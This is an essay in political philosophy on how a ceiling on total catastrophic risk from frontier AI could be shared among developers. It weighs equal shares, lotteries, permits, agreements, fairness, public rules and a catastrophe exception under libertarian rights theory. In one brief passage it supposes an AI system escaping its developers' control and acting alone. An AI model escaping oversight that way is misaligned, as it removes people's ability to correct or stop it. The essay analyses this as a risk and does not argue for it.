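Suppose people are allowed to limit the total risk, and they set a ceiling of 1% over five years. If ten developers each pose an independent 0.5% risk, the total is about 4.9% and must fall by about four fifths. Nozick denied that anyone may choose which risky acts continue, although he allowed people to decide this by agreement. But the ceiling has no effect until some person or rule determines whose risk must fall.

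There are many ways to stay below 1%. All ten developers can continue if each cuts its risk to about 0.1%, a fivefold reduction. Five can continue at 0.2% each if the other five stop. Two can continue unchanged if the other eight stop, for a total of 0.9975%. A third unchanged developer would bring the total to 1.49%.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measured risk as cumulative hazard, which is easier to divide. A probability P corresponds to a hazard of

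H = −ln(1 − P)

The risks from independent developers add up exactly when expressed as hazards rather than probabilities. The 1% ceiling is a hazard of 0.01005. A developer with a 0.5% risk uses 0.00501 of it, so at most two such developers fit under the ceiling. If ten developers share the ceiling equally, each is allowed a hazard of 0.001005.

A developer could keep to its share of the ceiling and still violate rights by its own act. Even a 0.1% risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, which is 100 times McCarthy's example of a high risk. The problem of choosing which developers to stop arises for whatever risk remains after people have stopped those they may stop regardless of the total.

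### First come, first served

Rothbard's theory of pollution seems to favor the oldest companies. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, he argued that someone who pollutes unused land acquires an easement, a right to keep sending the same amount of smoke or noise across it. If an airport opens among empty fields and people later build houses there, they can sue only over any increase in noise. By analogy, the first two developers might claim to own the whole 1%.

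The analogy fails because Rothbard's easement gives a polluter priority over its victims, not over other polluters. He held that a new airport is fully liable for noise that reaches existing houses. Nearly everyone alive today was born before frontier AI, so the developers resemble the new airport. Children born since then can't have lost their rights either. Rothbard thought people who move next to a factory knowingly accept its pollution, but nobody chooses when to be born, and he gave everyone an absolute right over their own body.

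An easement also covers only the original use. Rothbard approved of a ruling that let a telephone company add two wires across someone's land because they took up no extra space. He cited another in which a right to move carts did not include a right to drive cattle. A company could hardly use an easement it acquired by running an early chatbot to justify a far more dangerous system.

Blaming the last developers to enter leads to the same result. Two developers fit under the ceiling, so the third exceeded it and the next seven raised the total further. A rights theorist could accept this if the ceiling was public and the third company knew that no room was left. But if nobody had set a ceiling yet, the third did the same thing as the first two. It is also unclear when a company enters, since the oldest company may be the latest entrant if each new model counts as an entry.

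Either version would encourage companies to hurry if they expected it to become law. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the paper's illustrative baseline, the companies devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When the prize for winning rises from half to three quarters of the combined value of what the companies compete for and what they already own, they devote 95% of their computing power to capability, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. A permanent right to operate would make the prize more valuable.

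### Equal shares and lotteries

Giving each of the ten developers an equal share of the permitted risk, 0.1%, avoids choosing between them. A developer that has already cut its risk to 0.1% need not change anything. This is better than making every developer cut its risk by the same percentage, which would penalize the careful ones. A developer that can't reach 0.1% has to stop, but under a rule that applies to all ten.

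The equal claims may belong to the public rather than to the companies. A chapter on climate change published by E-International Relations defends limits on emissions by applying the Lockean proviso to the atmosphere, which it treats as a resource that belongs to everyone alike. If the world's capacity to bear risk is also a common resource, then eight billion people each hold an equal share of it. The ten companies would have to get their shares from the public, and an eleventh company would have as good a claim as the first.

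A lottery for two places gives each developer a one-in-five chance of keeping its 0.5% risk, so each developer's expected risk is 0.1%, the same as with equal shares. If all ten agree to the draw, Nozick can accept the result. If others impose it, they forcibly stop eight companies from doing what the two winners may continue to do. The result of a lottery also does not depend on safety, so in a real industry, where developers' risks differ, the two most dangerous could win.

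### Permits for sale

Under a scheme like the one Dales proposed for pollution, an authority could issue ten permits, each allowing a risk of 0.1%. A company that can reduce its risk cheaply would then sell permits to one that can't. A follower of Nozick has no objection to these trades, since they are voluntary, but can still ask who was entitled to set the number of permits and who owned them at the start.

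Giving existing developers permits to impose risk would reward them for having endangered people, and giving more permits to those with higher risks would reward the most dangerous developers most. Selling the permits and paying everyone a share of the proceeds would come closer to compensating people. But a person's right not to be killed belongs to him, and on Nozick's view no official may sell it without his consent. The highest bidders might also be the richest companies rather than the safest.

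Developers that stop might ask for compensation themselves. According to the chapter from E-International Relations, Nozick's theory requires payment to people who bear the burden of a restriction without benefiting from it. The owners and employees of AI companies would benefit, because a catastrophe would kill them too.

### The most useful developers, or none

Another rule is to admit developers in order of risk per unit of benefit, lowest first, until their total risk reaches the ceiling. Since all ten pose the same risk here, the rule selects the two that do the most good. An authority should count only the benefits that the other admitted developers wouldn't provide. If the two best companies make nearly identical products, a smaller one that specializes in medicine may deserve the second place.

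This suits McCarthy, who already weighed risks against benefits. It is harder to accept for anyone who treats rights as side constraints, because a company's freedom would depend on how useful it is to others. It is also hard to apply. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts convened at Oxford thought that benefits should count, but that nobody could yet compare them with risks effectively.

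Stopping all ten developers avoids having to choose among them. If a 0.5% risk violates rights by itself, people have a claim against every developer, and this is the right answer. If it doesn't, a total ban goes further than the 1% ceiling requires, since two developers could continue without exceeding it. Each of the ten can make that complaint, but at most two can be right that they should be exempt. People could instead stop all ten until the developers agree on how to divide the 1%. Outsiders would then not have to choose who continues, but they would still have to justify using force against all ten in the meantime.

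### Splitting and merging

Some of these rules depend on the number of companies, so a company can gain by changing that number. The table assumes that each place in the lottery allows a risk of up to 0.5%.

| Rule | One company splits into two | Two companies merge |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Its allowance rises from 0.10% to 0.18% | Their joint allowance falls from 0.20% to 0.11% |
| Lottery for two places | Its chance of a place rises from 20% to 35% | Their chance of at least one place falls from 38% to 22% |
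| First come, or last to enter | Both halves may claim the original starting date | A newcomer may claim an older partner's date |
| Tradable permits | No gain | No loss |
| Least risk per unit of benefit | One half can keep the useful products and leave the risk to the other | A risky company can buy a useful one to improve its ratio |
| Stop all | No gain | No loss |

With equal shares, if one company split into ten, the number of developers would rise to nineteen. Its ten parts could together impose a risk of 0.53%, more than it started with, while its nine rivals would each have to cut theirs to 0.05%. Regulators could prevent this by giving one share to each group of owners, but they would also need to keep equal shares from discouraging mergers that end a race. Permits avoid both problems because each permit covers a set amount of risk, however many companies there are. But a rich company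 could buy permits it doesn't need in order to shut out rivals.

### How engineers divide a total

Aircraft designers have long divided a total risk into parts. Regulators started from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, and assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic. They gave each an equal share:

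1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

This is the equal-shares rule without the moral difficulty, because aircraft parts have no rights. One manufacturer is also responsible for the whole aircraft, and no competitor can add another hundred failure conditions to it. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar budget for a single AI system, divided among its data, hardware and models. But keeping each part within its share limits the total risk only if the budget also covers any risk not assigned to a part. In the monitoring example, all ten developers would meet any limit on stand-alone risk, and the total would still be 4%.

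Nuclear regulators usually set limits for each plant. Britain's limits on the public's yearly risk of death, described earlier, apply to each plant separately, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. If 400 reactors each just met that benchmark, one core would be seriously damaged every 25 years on average. A limit per plant still protects individuals fairly well, because an accident mainly threatens people nearby and few people live near many plants. A limit per AI developer would work less well, because every developer's catastrophe would threaten the same people.

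Rules for rocket launches come closer to a ceiling. American regulators used to allow 30 expected casualties per million launches from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three hazards together (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). An operator can now accept more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from blast. But the limit applies to each launch separately, and the regulator doesn't divide a yearly total among rocket companies.

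### Proposed limits for frontier AI

Most proposals for AI apply to one model or system at a time. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the EU's code of practice gives companies too little guidance on setting the measurable risk tiers it requires. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime in which the US government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

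*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty requiring strict oversight of AI development above a set amount of computing power. An international network of safety institutes could pause that development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes could therefore limit the industry, but the computing threshold only determines which projects they examine, not how much total risk they should allow.

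Companies' own limits are hard to compare or add up. xAI's framework includes a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no company that stated its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers.

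In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to translate such limits into common minimum standards. For hacking, they estimated the extra harm a model would cause per year, adjusted for how widely the company releases it. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed watching for a break in the trend of AI progress. Companies could adopt stricter standards, but a rival with weak standards could no longer set the level for the others. The common standards would still apply to each company's models separately.

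*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives the clearest numerical limit on a company. It suggests, as an example, a maximum existential risk of 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Over a year, one company at this limit would create a risk of 11%, and ten independent companies would create a risk of 70%. To keep the total risk from ten companies below 1% over five years, the monthly limit would have to be 600 times lower. The group had in mind a short and exceptionally dangerous period with about three leading companies. It estimated that such a cap would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

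None of these proposals sets a maximum for the industry's total risk. Caputo and colleagues observed that discussions often focus on each company's procedures, although "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". They called for ways to work out how much each company contributes. Koessler and colleagues did not say clearly whether a developer should count its rivals' risks when it compares its own with a threshold. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Gan pointed out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

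One way to avoid dividing a total is to have only one developer. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a single government-controlled project could set its own thresholds for pausing without worrying that rivals would undercut them. Any limit on the project would then apply to the whole industry. But forming the project would mean closing or absorbing the other developers, so someone would have to choose among them at the start.

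### Can anyone measure a 0.1% risk?

A regulator who enforces equal shares in the worked example must be able to tell a developer with a 0.1% risk from one with a 0.5% risk, which nobody can do yet. Engineers can show with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in a thousand uses by running it about 3,000 times without a failure, provided its failures are independent. Regulators can't test a developer this way, because its next five years will happen only once and nobody would be left to record a catastrophe.

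Aviation doesn't rely on such tests for its strictest limit either. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one aircraft. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore describes the figure as a target for the safety argument rather than a measured result. Engineers support that argument with tests of individual parts and long experience of how those parts fail, and AI developers have much less of both.

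Even familiar harms are hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They had to rely on judgment for many of their other figures. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit.

Errors matter more when developers have a reason to understate their risks, a problem that Koessler and colleagues also raised. Suppose all ten developers have a true risk of 0.5%, but four report 0.25% and the rest report 1%. A regulator who chooses the developers with the lowest reported risks will let those four continue, for a reported total just under 1% and a true total of about 2%. Outside assessors would help with dishonesty, but even honest estimates vary, and the rule would still tend to select companies whose estimates were too low.

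A ceiling also requires a forecast of how quickly research can make AI safer, which nobody has measured. In Gan's illustrative scenario, without further safety research, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Using all available computing power, researchers could halve the danger every 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17 months to meet the ceiling. Fear of foreign rivals limits the whole period to 30 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break either the ceiling or the deadline.

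Most substitutes limit something that outsiders can observe. The AI Futures Project suggested a temporary pause, a rule that companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, and a nine-month delay before they use new models for AI research. As Gan explained, such rules fix how companies use their computers but not the resulting risk, while a ceiling fixes the risk, however long a delay that requires. The rules are easier to check than a ceiling, but two companies that use their computers in the same way may pose very different risks.

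Other substitutes rely on judgment. Caputo and colleagues recommended numerical estimates where possible, scenarios of increasing severity where they aren't, and tests of dangerous abilities as a last resort. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets conservative limits on such abilities because reliable risk estimates are missing. A developer could also submit a safety case for independent review, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes.

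A reviewer can reject a bad safety case without knowing whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.5%. But if all ten developers submit good safety cases, the reviewer has no basis for deciding which eight should stop. A limit on something observable is easier to divide among developers. For instance, a regulator could cap the industry's computing power for frontier training and divide it equally or sell it. But careful developers would get no credit for being careful, and the regulator would still have to guess how much computing power corresponds to a total risk of 1%.

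## Can a collective restriction rest on individual rights alone?

A limit on total risk achieves little unless someone is permitted to enforce it against a developer that refuses to comply. The force principle permits enforcement only if one person acting alone would be permitted to do it, and the independence principle only if the developer's own act is serious enough. If a developer already wrongs people by imposing a 0.5% risk of killing everyone, restricting that developer satisfies both principles. Restrictions are harder to justify for the smaller risks that remain once acts that are wrong in themselves have stopped, and for dangers that arise only from many developers' systems together. Self-defence, agreement, fairness, public rules or the threat of catastrophe might justify a restriction in these cases.

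### Pooled self-defence

If each person may defend himself against the total danger from AI, a protective agency may defend all its clients against it without breaking the force principle.

Pooling individual rights can't create a right that nobody had, so a collective restriction can rest on those rights alone only if one person may use force against someone whose contribution to a danger is harmless on its own.

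Suppose you are trapped under a footbridge that can hold seven people. Ten hikers who don't know one another are about to cross, and you can save yourself only by shutting a gate in front of three of them. Most people would say you may shut it, although none of the three would have endangered you by crossing alone. If they are right, a lone person may sometimes resist a danger that others pose only in combination, which would contradict the independence principle but not the force principle. This is an easy case, though, because the gate delays the hikers by only a few minutes. You also stop whichever three are nearest, and Nozick denied that anyone may choose who continues.

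One of Nozick's own rules offers partial protection without giving up either principle. Under this rule, if people know that an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, they may not act until they have checked the condition from the best position they can feasibly reach. On this basis, an agency could stop people from punishing its clients by unreliable methods or methods of unknown reliability.

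A developer knows that releasing a system would kill people if the system were dangerous enough. By analogy, it may not release the system until it has checked as thoroughly as it can, and others may stop it if it hasn't. This duty applies to each developer whatever its rivals do. However, it doesn't limit the total risk, because ten developers could each check as thoroughly as possible and still leave a small risk. Rabinowitz also found Nozick vague about how people should identify the best method available.

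Someone also has to pay for pooled defence. Suppose restricting the developers, including any compensation owed to them, costs $80 billion a year, or $10 for each person in the world. Everyone might prefer paying $10 to facing the danger, but people who don't pay get the same protection, so many will wait for others to pay. Rabinowitz pointed out that Nozick's agency could not tax these people for their share, since they never agreed to buy anything.

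### Agreement and holdouts

Consent avoids these conflicts, since the other parties have a right to hold a developer to a contract it has signed. But each developer, like Nozick's independents, may gain by refusing to sign.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 0.5% risk, for a total of 2.5%. If all five cut their risks to 0.2%, the total falls to 1.0%. If one refuses and the other four still make the cut, the total is 1.3%. The holdout's owners and employees still get about four fifths of the extra safety, and their company gives up nothing. To reach 1.0% without the holdout's help, the other four would each have to cut their risk to about 0.13%.

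The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced in November 2026, falls well short of such a contract. Six governments and ten companies signed it on 9 November, and it remained open to others, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had grown to nine governments with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but had fallen to nine companies because it no longer included Japan's Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft were on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, although Scott Bessent had taken part in the discussions for the United States.

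The signatories agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But they set no common limit on risk, so a developer could keep all these promises while its own risk and the total risk increased. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

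Companies that stay out of one agreement may join another. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google signed the Dumfries House Principles in December, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The agreement consists of ten principles for "responsible development". More signatures make an agreement more useful only if its terms require the signatories to reduce their risks.

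Even an agreement that every developer signs may be unfair. In the example with five developers, one might refuse to sign unless it can keep a risk of 0.4%. The others would then have to cut theirs to about 0.15% each to reach the same total. They might accept because the alternative is no agreement. Rabinowitz objected that Nozick's reliance on consent lets people with more bargaining power get better terms, however unfair the result. The people most at risk may have no power to bargain, because eight billion of them can't easily organise and negotiate with five companies.

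Rabinowitz also doubted that such agreements would bind people who disagree about their rights. Suppose a developer believes it has a right to impose a 0.5% risk and accepts a limit of 0.2% only because others threaten to shut it down. It will think they extorted its signature. People who believe that any risk of extinction wrongs them may feel the same way about having to accept 0.2%. On Nozick's theory, an agreement made under a wrongful threat isn't binding, so the parties must first settle what their rights are.

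### The principle of fairness

The philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls proposed a principle that would bind holdouts without their consent. When people restrict their liberty under the rules of a just scheme that benefits everyone, they have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. Nozick called this the principle of fairness. He saw that if people could enforce it, a government would no longer need everyone's consent.

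Nozick rejected the principle. In his main counterexample, your 364 adult neighbours find a public address system and assign each adult, including you, one day a year to play records, tell stories and read the news. After you have enjoyed listening for 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to take it, since you might prefer no broadcasts at all to giving up a day.

Nozick thought that requiring people to contribute to the scheme would be too demanding even if each person gained more from it than he gave up by doing his share. A person who barely gained would owe as much as one who loved the broadcasts, and a person who wanted a different scheme would have to support the one he was trying to replace. Nozick also objected to enforcement, arguing that people who throw books into your house may not seize money from you to pay for them, even if you like the books.

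Rabinowitz replied that these examples involve benefits nobody needs for protection. He proposed limiting the principle to rules that make people's rights more secure. It would apply to a person only if the rules are meant to cover him, he knows about them and receives their protection, and he is better off obeying the rules and being protected than doing neither.

Rabinowitz gave two examples in which it seems reasonable to charge someone for help he never requested: hiring an ambulance for a man lying unconscious in the street, and boarding up a neighbour's windows after a storm while he is away and unreachable. He thought there were other reasons not to insist on consent in the case of many small risks. Asking everyone would be very expensive, and because people who refuse would get the protection anyway, everyone has a selfish reason to refuse.

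He also thought that holdouts treat the others unfairly by making it more expensive for them to bring the risk down and by gaining a business advantage over them. Both complaints apply to the developer that keeps its 0.5% risk. The others must cut theirs to 0.13% to make up for it, and the holdout may sell more capable models than they can.

The two rescue cases don't quite support using force against a developer. The unconscious man and the absent neighbour can't consent or refuse, while the developer has refused. The rescuers also want only their costs back, but the developer would have to change or close its business.

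Rabinowitz's requirement that the person be better off creates another problem. Suppose the agreement among five developers lowers everyone's risk of death by 1.5 percentage points. If a life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth $150,000 to each person, or $1.5 billion to a company with 10,000 owners and employees. If obeying the rules costs the company $20 billion, the repaired principle doesn't bind it. The principle would therefore not bind some of the companies with the strongest financial reasons to go ahead.

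Fairness also applies only after others have begun to restrain themselves. The Paris Call sets no common limit, so companies that haven't signed it can't be taking advantage of signatories who obey one. An enforceable fairness principle could help a group of careful developers deal with a reckless rival, but it couldn't establish the first limit when every developer refuses one.

If people may enforce the principle, they also claim a power that none of them has alone, the power to make and enforce rules. Rabinowitz conceded that this violates both the force principle and the independence principle. He also thought it arbitrary to let whoever acted first publish rules for everyone else. He therefore thought that anyone who accepted the repaired principle should also accept a general theory of public authority.

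### Rights that depend on public rules

Rabinowitz called this theory the natural position. It begins with the idea that people can meet some moral requirements only by making public rules that coordinate their behaviour. No one may impose these rules alone, so there must be principles for deciding who may make, interpret and enforce them. Everyone also has a natural duty to do their fair share to set up and support procedures that satisfy those principles.

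Traffic rules show how this could work. Driving on the left wrongs nobody before there is a rule about which side to use, but it endangers others once they have to drive on the right. Similarly, people might have a right not to face excessive total risk, but this right might create no definite duty for any one developer until a public rule divides the permitted total among developers. We can then judge each developer by whether it has kept to its own limit.

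A collective limit doesn't preserve the independence principle, because it depends on how many other developers there are and how much risk they impose. It also doesn't preserve the force principle, because no person acting alone could make the rule. But Rabinowitz thought it was compatible with Nozick's deeper idea that nobody is a resource for others. Such rules protect people from each other's risks, and he saw no reason why respect for separate persons should require judging each risky act in isolation.

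As an example, Rabinowitz suggested that people may forbid a risky act if a public rule prohibits it and the whole system of rules has four features:

- it compensates anyone whose boundary a risky act crosses;
- it compensates anyone whom a prohibition disadvantages;
- officials enforce it effectively and impartially;
- it maximises utility.

He stressed that this was not a utilitarian solution, because utility matters only once the system provides the compensation. He didn't claim it was the best solution either.

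It fits ordinary risks better than the risk of extinction. Nobody could receive compensation after extinction, so the first condition seems to rule out any AI system that might kill everyone, however small the chance. Rabinowitz also defended public rules by pointing out that each person both creates and bears risks over a lifetime. Since few people create the risk from frontier AI, impartial rules would have to give special attention to those who only bear it.

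The philosopher Kevin Vallier tried to justify a restriction without giving up full natural rights. Vallier (2017), in *Should Natural Rights Libertarians Support Carbon Mitigation?*, argued that libertarians should accept a carbon tax or a similar policy under four conditions:

1. Human emissions create more than a trivial risk of violating the rights of people whom the state has a duty to protect.
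2. The policy protects them effectively.
3. It falls on the people responsible for the problem, coerces as few of them as possible, and uses the least coercive means.
4. No voluntary alternative that respects rights is feasible.

He admitted that no person or small group emits enough to create such a risk alone. But he thought libertarians should be willing to hold large, scattered groups accountable for damage to property. In his view, nobody has a right to emit a sizeable amount of carbon, so a tax on emitters is a penalty rather than theft.

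On the natural position, a person's duties depend partly on public rules, while Vallier holds that the emitters lack the right even before there is a tax. But he doesn't explain why an emitter whose emissions alone would harm nobody loses his right because many others emit too. Under the independence principle, other people's emissions can't take that right away. A libertarian can use Vallier's conditions to decide how to restrict a group once he has accepted that its members are answerable for what they do together.

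Frontier AI meets some of these conditions more easily than carbon emissions do. A few companies produce most of the danger, so a regulator knows whom to restrict. But the third condition's demands can conflict. A regulator could bring ten developers under the 1% ceiling by closing eight, which coerces the fewest companies, or by making all ten cut their risks, which may coerce each company less. Vallier doesn't say whether it matters more to coerce fewer companies or to coerce each one less.

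On the fourth condition, he compared carbon taxes with geo-engineering, such as spraying particles that reflect sunlight, which he thought might interfere less with property rights. For AI, the alternatives might include better defences or a voluntary agreement with real limits. The condition also needs a time limit, because people could never use force if they always had to wait and see whether the next agreement would work.

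### An exception for catastrophe

Rights might also give way when a disaster is bad enough. Nozick left this open in a footnote about "catastrophic moral horror". Michael Huemer, a philosopher known for arguing against political authority, explained why someone who values liberty might need such an exception. In *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer, 2020), he argued that freedom and advancing technology together threaten human survival.

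Technology tends to become more powerful, cheaper and easier to use, and almost any tool that can do great good can also do great harm. If this trend continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everyone, and at least one of the world's eight billion people will want to. For example, an affordable device for altering organisms might let an amateur make a virus that spreads as easily as Covid-19 and is as deadly as AIDS.

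Huemer considered three responses. First, governments could control the most dangerous technologies, but they may not foresee them all. Second, people could build defences, but attacking is usually cheaper than defending. During the Cold War, for example, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built missile defences, America would build more missiles. Third, everyone, including government officials, could live under constant surveillance. Huemer called this third option tyranny and asked his readers to suggest a better one.

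His argument also concerns many small risks. Suppose each of eight billion people has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is more than 99.9%. To guard against a few people, surveillance would restrict billions who would never hurt anyone. Frontier developers are a much easier case, because there are few of them and their data centres are hard to hide. Controlling these developers would not require watching everyone, unless dangerous systems became cheap enough for anyone to build or copy.

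Huemer also counted future generations. If humanity lasts another million years at its present size, about 100 trillion people will live, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. This argument fits utilitarianism better than a theory of rights, because people who never come into existence have no boundaries to cross. A rights theorist would have to rely on the claims of people who will actually live.

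In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, the philosopher Jared Warren (2026) questioned whether Nozick's rights were ever absolute and distinguished three kinds of right. If rights are absolute, nobody may cross a person's boundary without that person's consent. "Bounded absolute" rights allow exceptions when a person can't be asked, when catastrophe is imminent, and when a small crossing prevents another. For instance, you might run across someone's land to escape an axe murderer. "Restricted" rights allow further exceptions.

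According to Warren, Nozick accepted only restricted rights, because he let an agency forbid risky acts without the actors' consent if it compensated them. Nozick could reply that a properly compensated prohibition violates no right. Even so, he allowed force against someone who had not harmed anybody and might never do so. A follower of Nozick therefore can't reject every restriction on AI simply because the developer hasn't consented or caused any harm.

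Warren thought this flexibility was a mistake, but his stricter view may still allow an exception for catastrophe. His example was Professor Evil, who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. He noted that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make an exception in such cases. He expressed doubts about the other two exceptions but not this one.

Warren limited the exception to imminent catastrophes, so using it to restrict AI developers would extend it beyond that limit. Professor Evil's machine is ready to use, while a developer's 0.5% risk may be spread over five years. Waiting until an AI catastrophe is imminent may be too late to prevent it. But if the exception covers any chance of catastrophe at any time, it could justify force against almost anyone, so someone has to decide how likely and how imminent the catastrophe must be.

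The exception is compatible with the force principle, since a lone person could presumably stop Professor Evil, but it conflicts with the independence principle when the people it restricts have done nothing wrong. It also need not be limited to people who contribute to the danger, so it might allow a government to seize a chip factory or force safety researchers to work. The clean hands principle, by contrast, permits force only against people who take part in imposing the risk.

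### Has the developer wronged anyone?

A strict libertarian can object that all these arguments, except the one from consent, permit force against companies that may have wronged nobody. Kinsella (2025) argued that people who believe in "non-absolute" rights condone aggression in some circumstances. On this view, people who forcibly close a developer that hasn't attacked anybody are the aggressors, even if the restriction would save lives.

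Warren distinguished between starting to cross a boundary and making a crossing more likely. An armed robber who tries to enter your house has started to cross your boundary, so you may resist even if you can't be certain his gun is loaded. Known robbers who meet for pizza have only made a robbery more likely, so you may not attack them. Warren also objected that Nozick would let an agency use force when it didn't know how risky an activity was. This objection applies to AI, because nobody can reliably measure the risk a developer poses.

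However, developing a dangerous AI system differs from meeting for pizza, because the robbers must still decide to rob you after they meet. If an AI system can escape its developers' control and act without them, training or releasing it may be the last human decision before the catastrophe. That makes the developer more like someone who lets a dangerous animal loose than someone who has pizza with robbers. The case is less clear when a criminal would have to misuse the system to cause the catastrophe.

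The libertarian's reply is stronger in the monitoring example, where there are ten developers and the world can monitor at most seven. Each developer's systems would be safe if there were fewer developers, so none has released anything that is dangerous by itself. Someone who wants to stop three of the ten must admit that he is using force because of the total number of developers. He can say that the developers knew about each other and refused to cooperate, but a strict libertarian doesn't recognise a duty to cooperate without a contract.

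### Who restrains the enforcer?

A body that could restrict every developer would need the power to inspect data centres, cut off chip supplies and shut down companies that resist. An anarchist also worries that it might use this power for other purposes, or take over the AI systems for itself.

Warren traces part of this concern to a letter that the anarchist Roy Childs wrote to the novelist Ayn Rand in 1969. Rand supported a minimal state but opposed initiating force. Childs asked what her state would do if a peaceful competitor offered to protect people instead. The state would be initiating force if it shut the competitor down, but if it didn't, it would give up its monopoly and no longer be a state. An AI regulator faces a similar choice when a developer rejects its authority but has violated nobody's rights.

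Consent doesn't solve this problem if one agency is already dominant. Rabinowitz pointed out that Nozick's agency could attach almost any condition to its protection. For example, it could require people who live near factories to accept the danger without compensation. People might agree because nobody else could protect them. An agency with investments in AI could likewise make its clients give up their complaints about the risk, and on Nozick's theory their agreement would be voluntary.

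The catastrophe exception can also be turned against governments. Rabinowitz wondered whether an anarchist might use force to prevent a state from forming, on the grounds that states tend to end in moral catastrophe. A reader of Huemer's essay argued that states have been the most effective means of destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that the danger from private individuals remained.

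An anarchist may fear any organization strong enough to control everyone. That fear is a good reason to give a regulator narrow powers and to let outsiders watch it. Limiting a few companies takes much less power than monitoring eight billion people. The fear is a weaker reason to have no regulator, because a developer that built systems far more capable than anyone else's might also become too powerful to resist.

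### Developers under different governments

No single government controls every frontier developer, so governments can be holdouts just as companies can. Suppose that, of five developers with independent 0.5% risks, three are in one country and two in another. If the first country makes its three companies cut their risks to 0.2%, the total falls from 2.5% to 1.6%. To reach 1.0% on its own, it would have to close all three. The second country could then gain most of the safety benefit while its own companies took the closed companies' customers.

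Borders make no difference to a person's natural rights. If people may defend themselves against a developer at home, they may in principle defend themselves against one abroad, and a government may do it for them. But an attack on a foreign data centre might kill innocent people or start a war, so in most cases it would be disproportionate even if the right of self-defence were strong.

If each developer's own risk is permissible, the problem is the same as in Rabinowitz's lake case, where no single factory across the water pollutes enough to give the people downwind a right to close it. Those people can only ask for an agreement. Companies sometimes agree to more than their governments do. For instance, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although the United States didn't.

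Two governments may also disagree in good faith about what rights people have. Nozick imagined two libertarian protection agencies fighting because one enforced copyright and the other thought copyright violated people's rights. Similarly, one government might think that imposing a 0.1% risk of extinction wrongs everyone, while another thinks it wrongs nobody. Each would regard the other's use of force as aggression.

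The natural position is that both governments have a duty to help set up a fair procedure for settling the matter. A government that refuses fails in that duty, but that doesn't entitle its rival to impose whatever limit it likes. An exception for catastrophe would let either government act alone, which makes it the most useful justification in an emergency and the easiest to abuse.

### What each justification gives up

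The table covers restrictions on developers whose own risks are too small to wrong anyone.

| Justification | Keeps the force principle? | Keeps the independence principle? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled self-defence | Yes, if one person could resist the total danger | No | Protection for people whose acts would be harmless alone |
| Agreement | Yes | Yes | Any power over holdouts |
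| Fairness limited to preventing harm | No | No | The need for consent once others have accepted limits |
| Public rules | No | No | The idea that people's duties are complete without institutions |
| Exception for catastrophe | Yes, if one person could use it | No | The idea that rights never give way |
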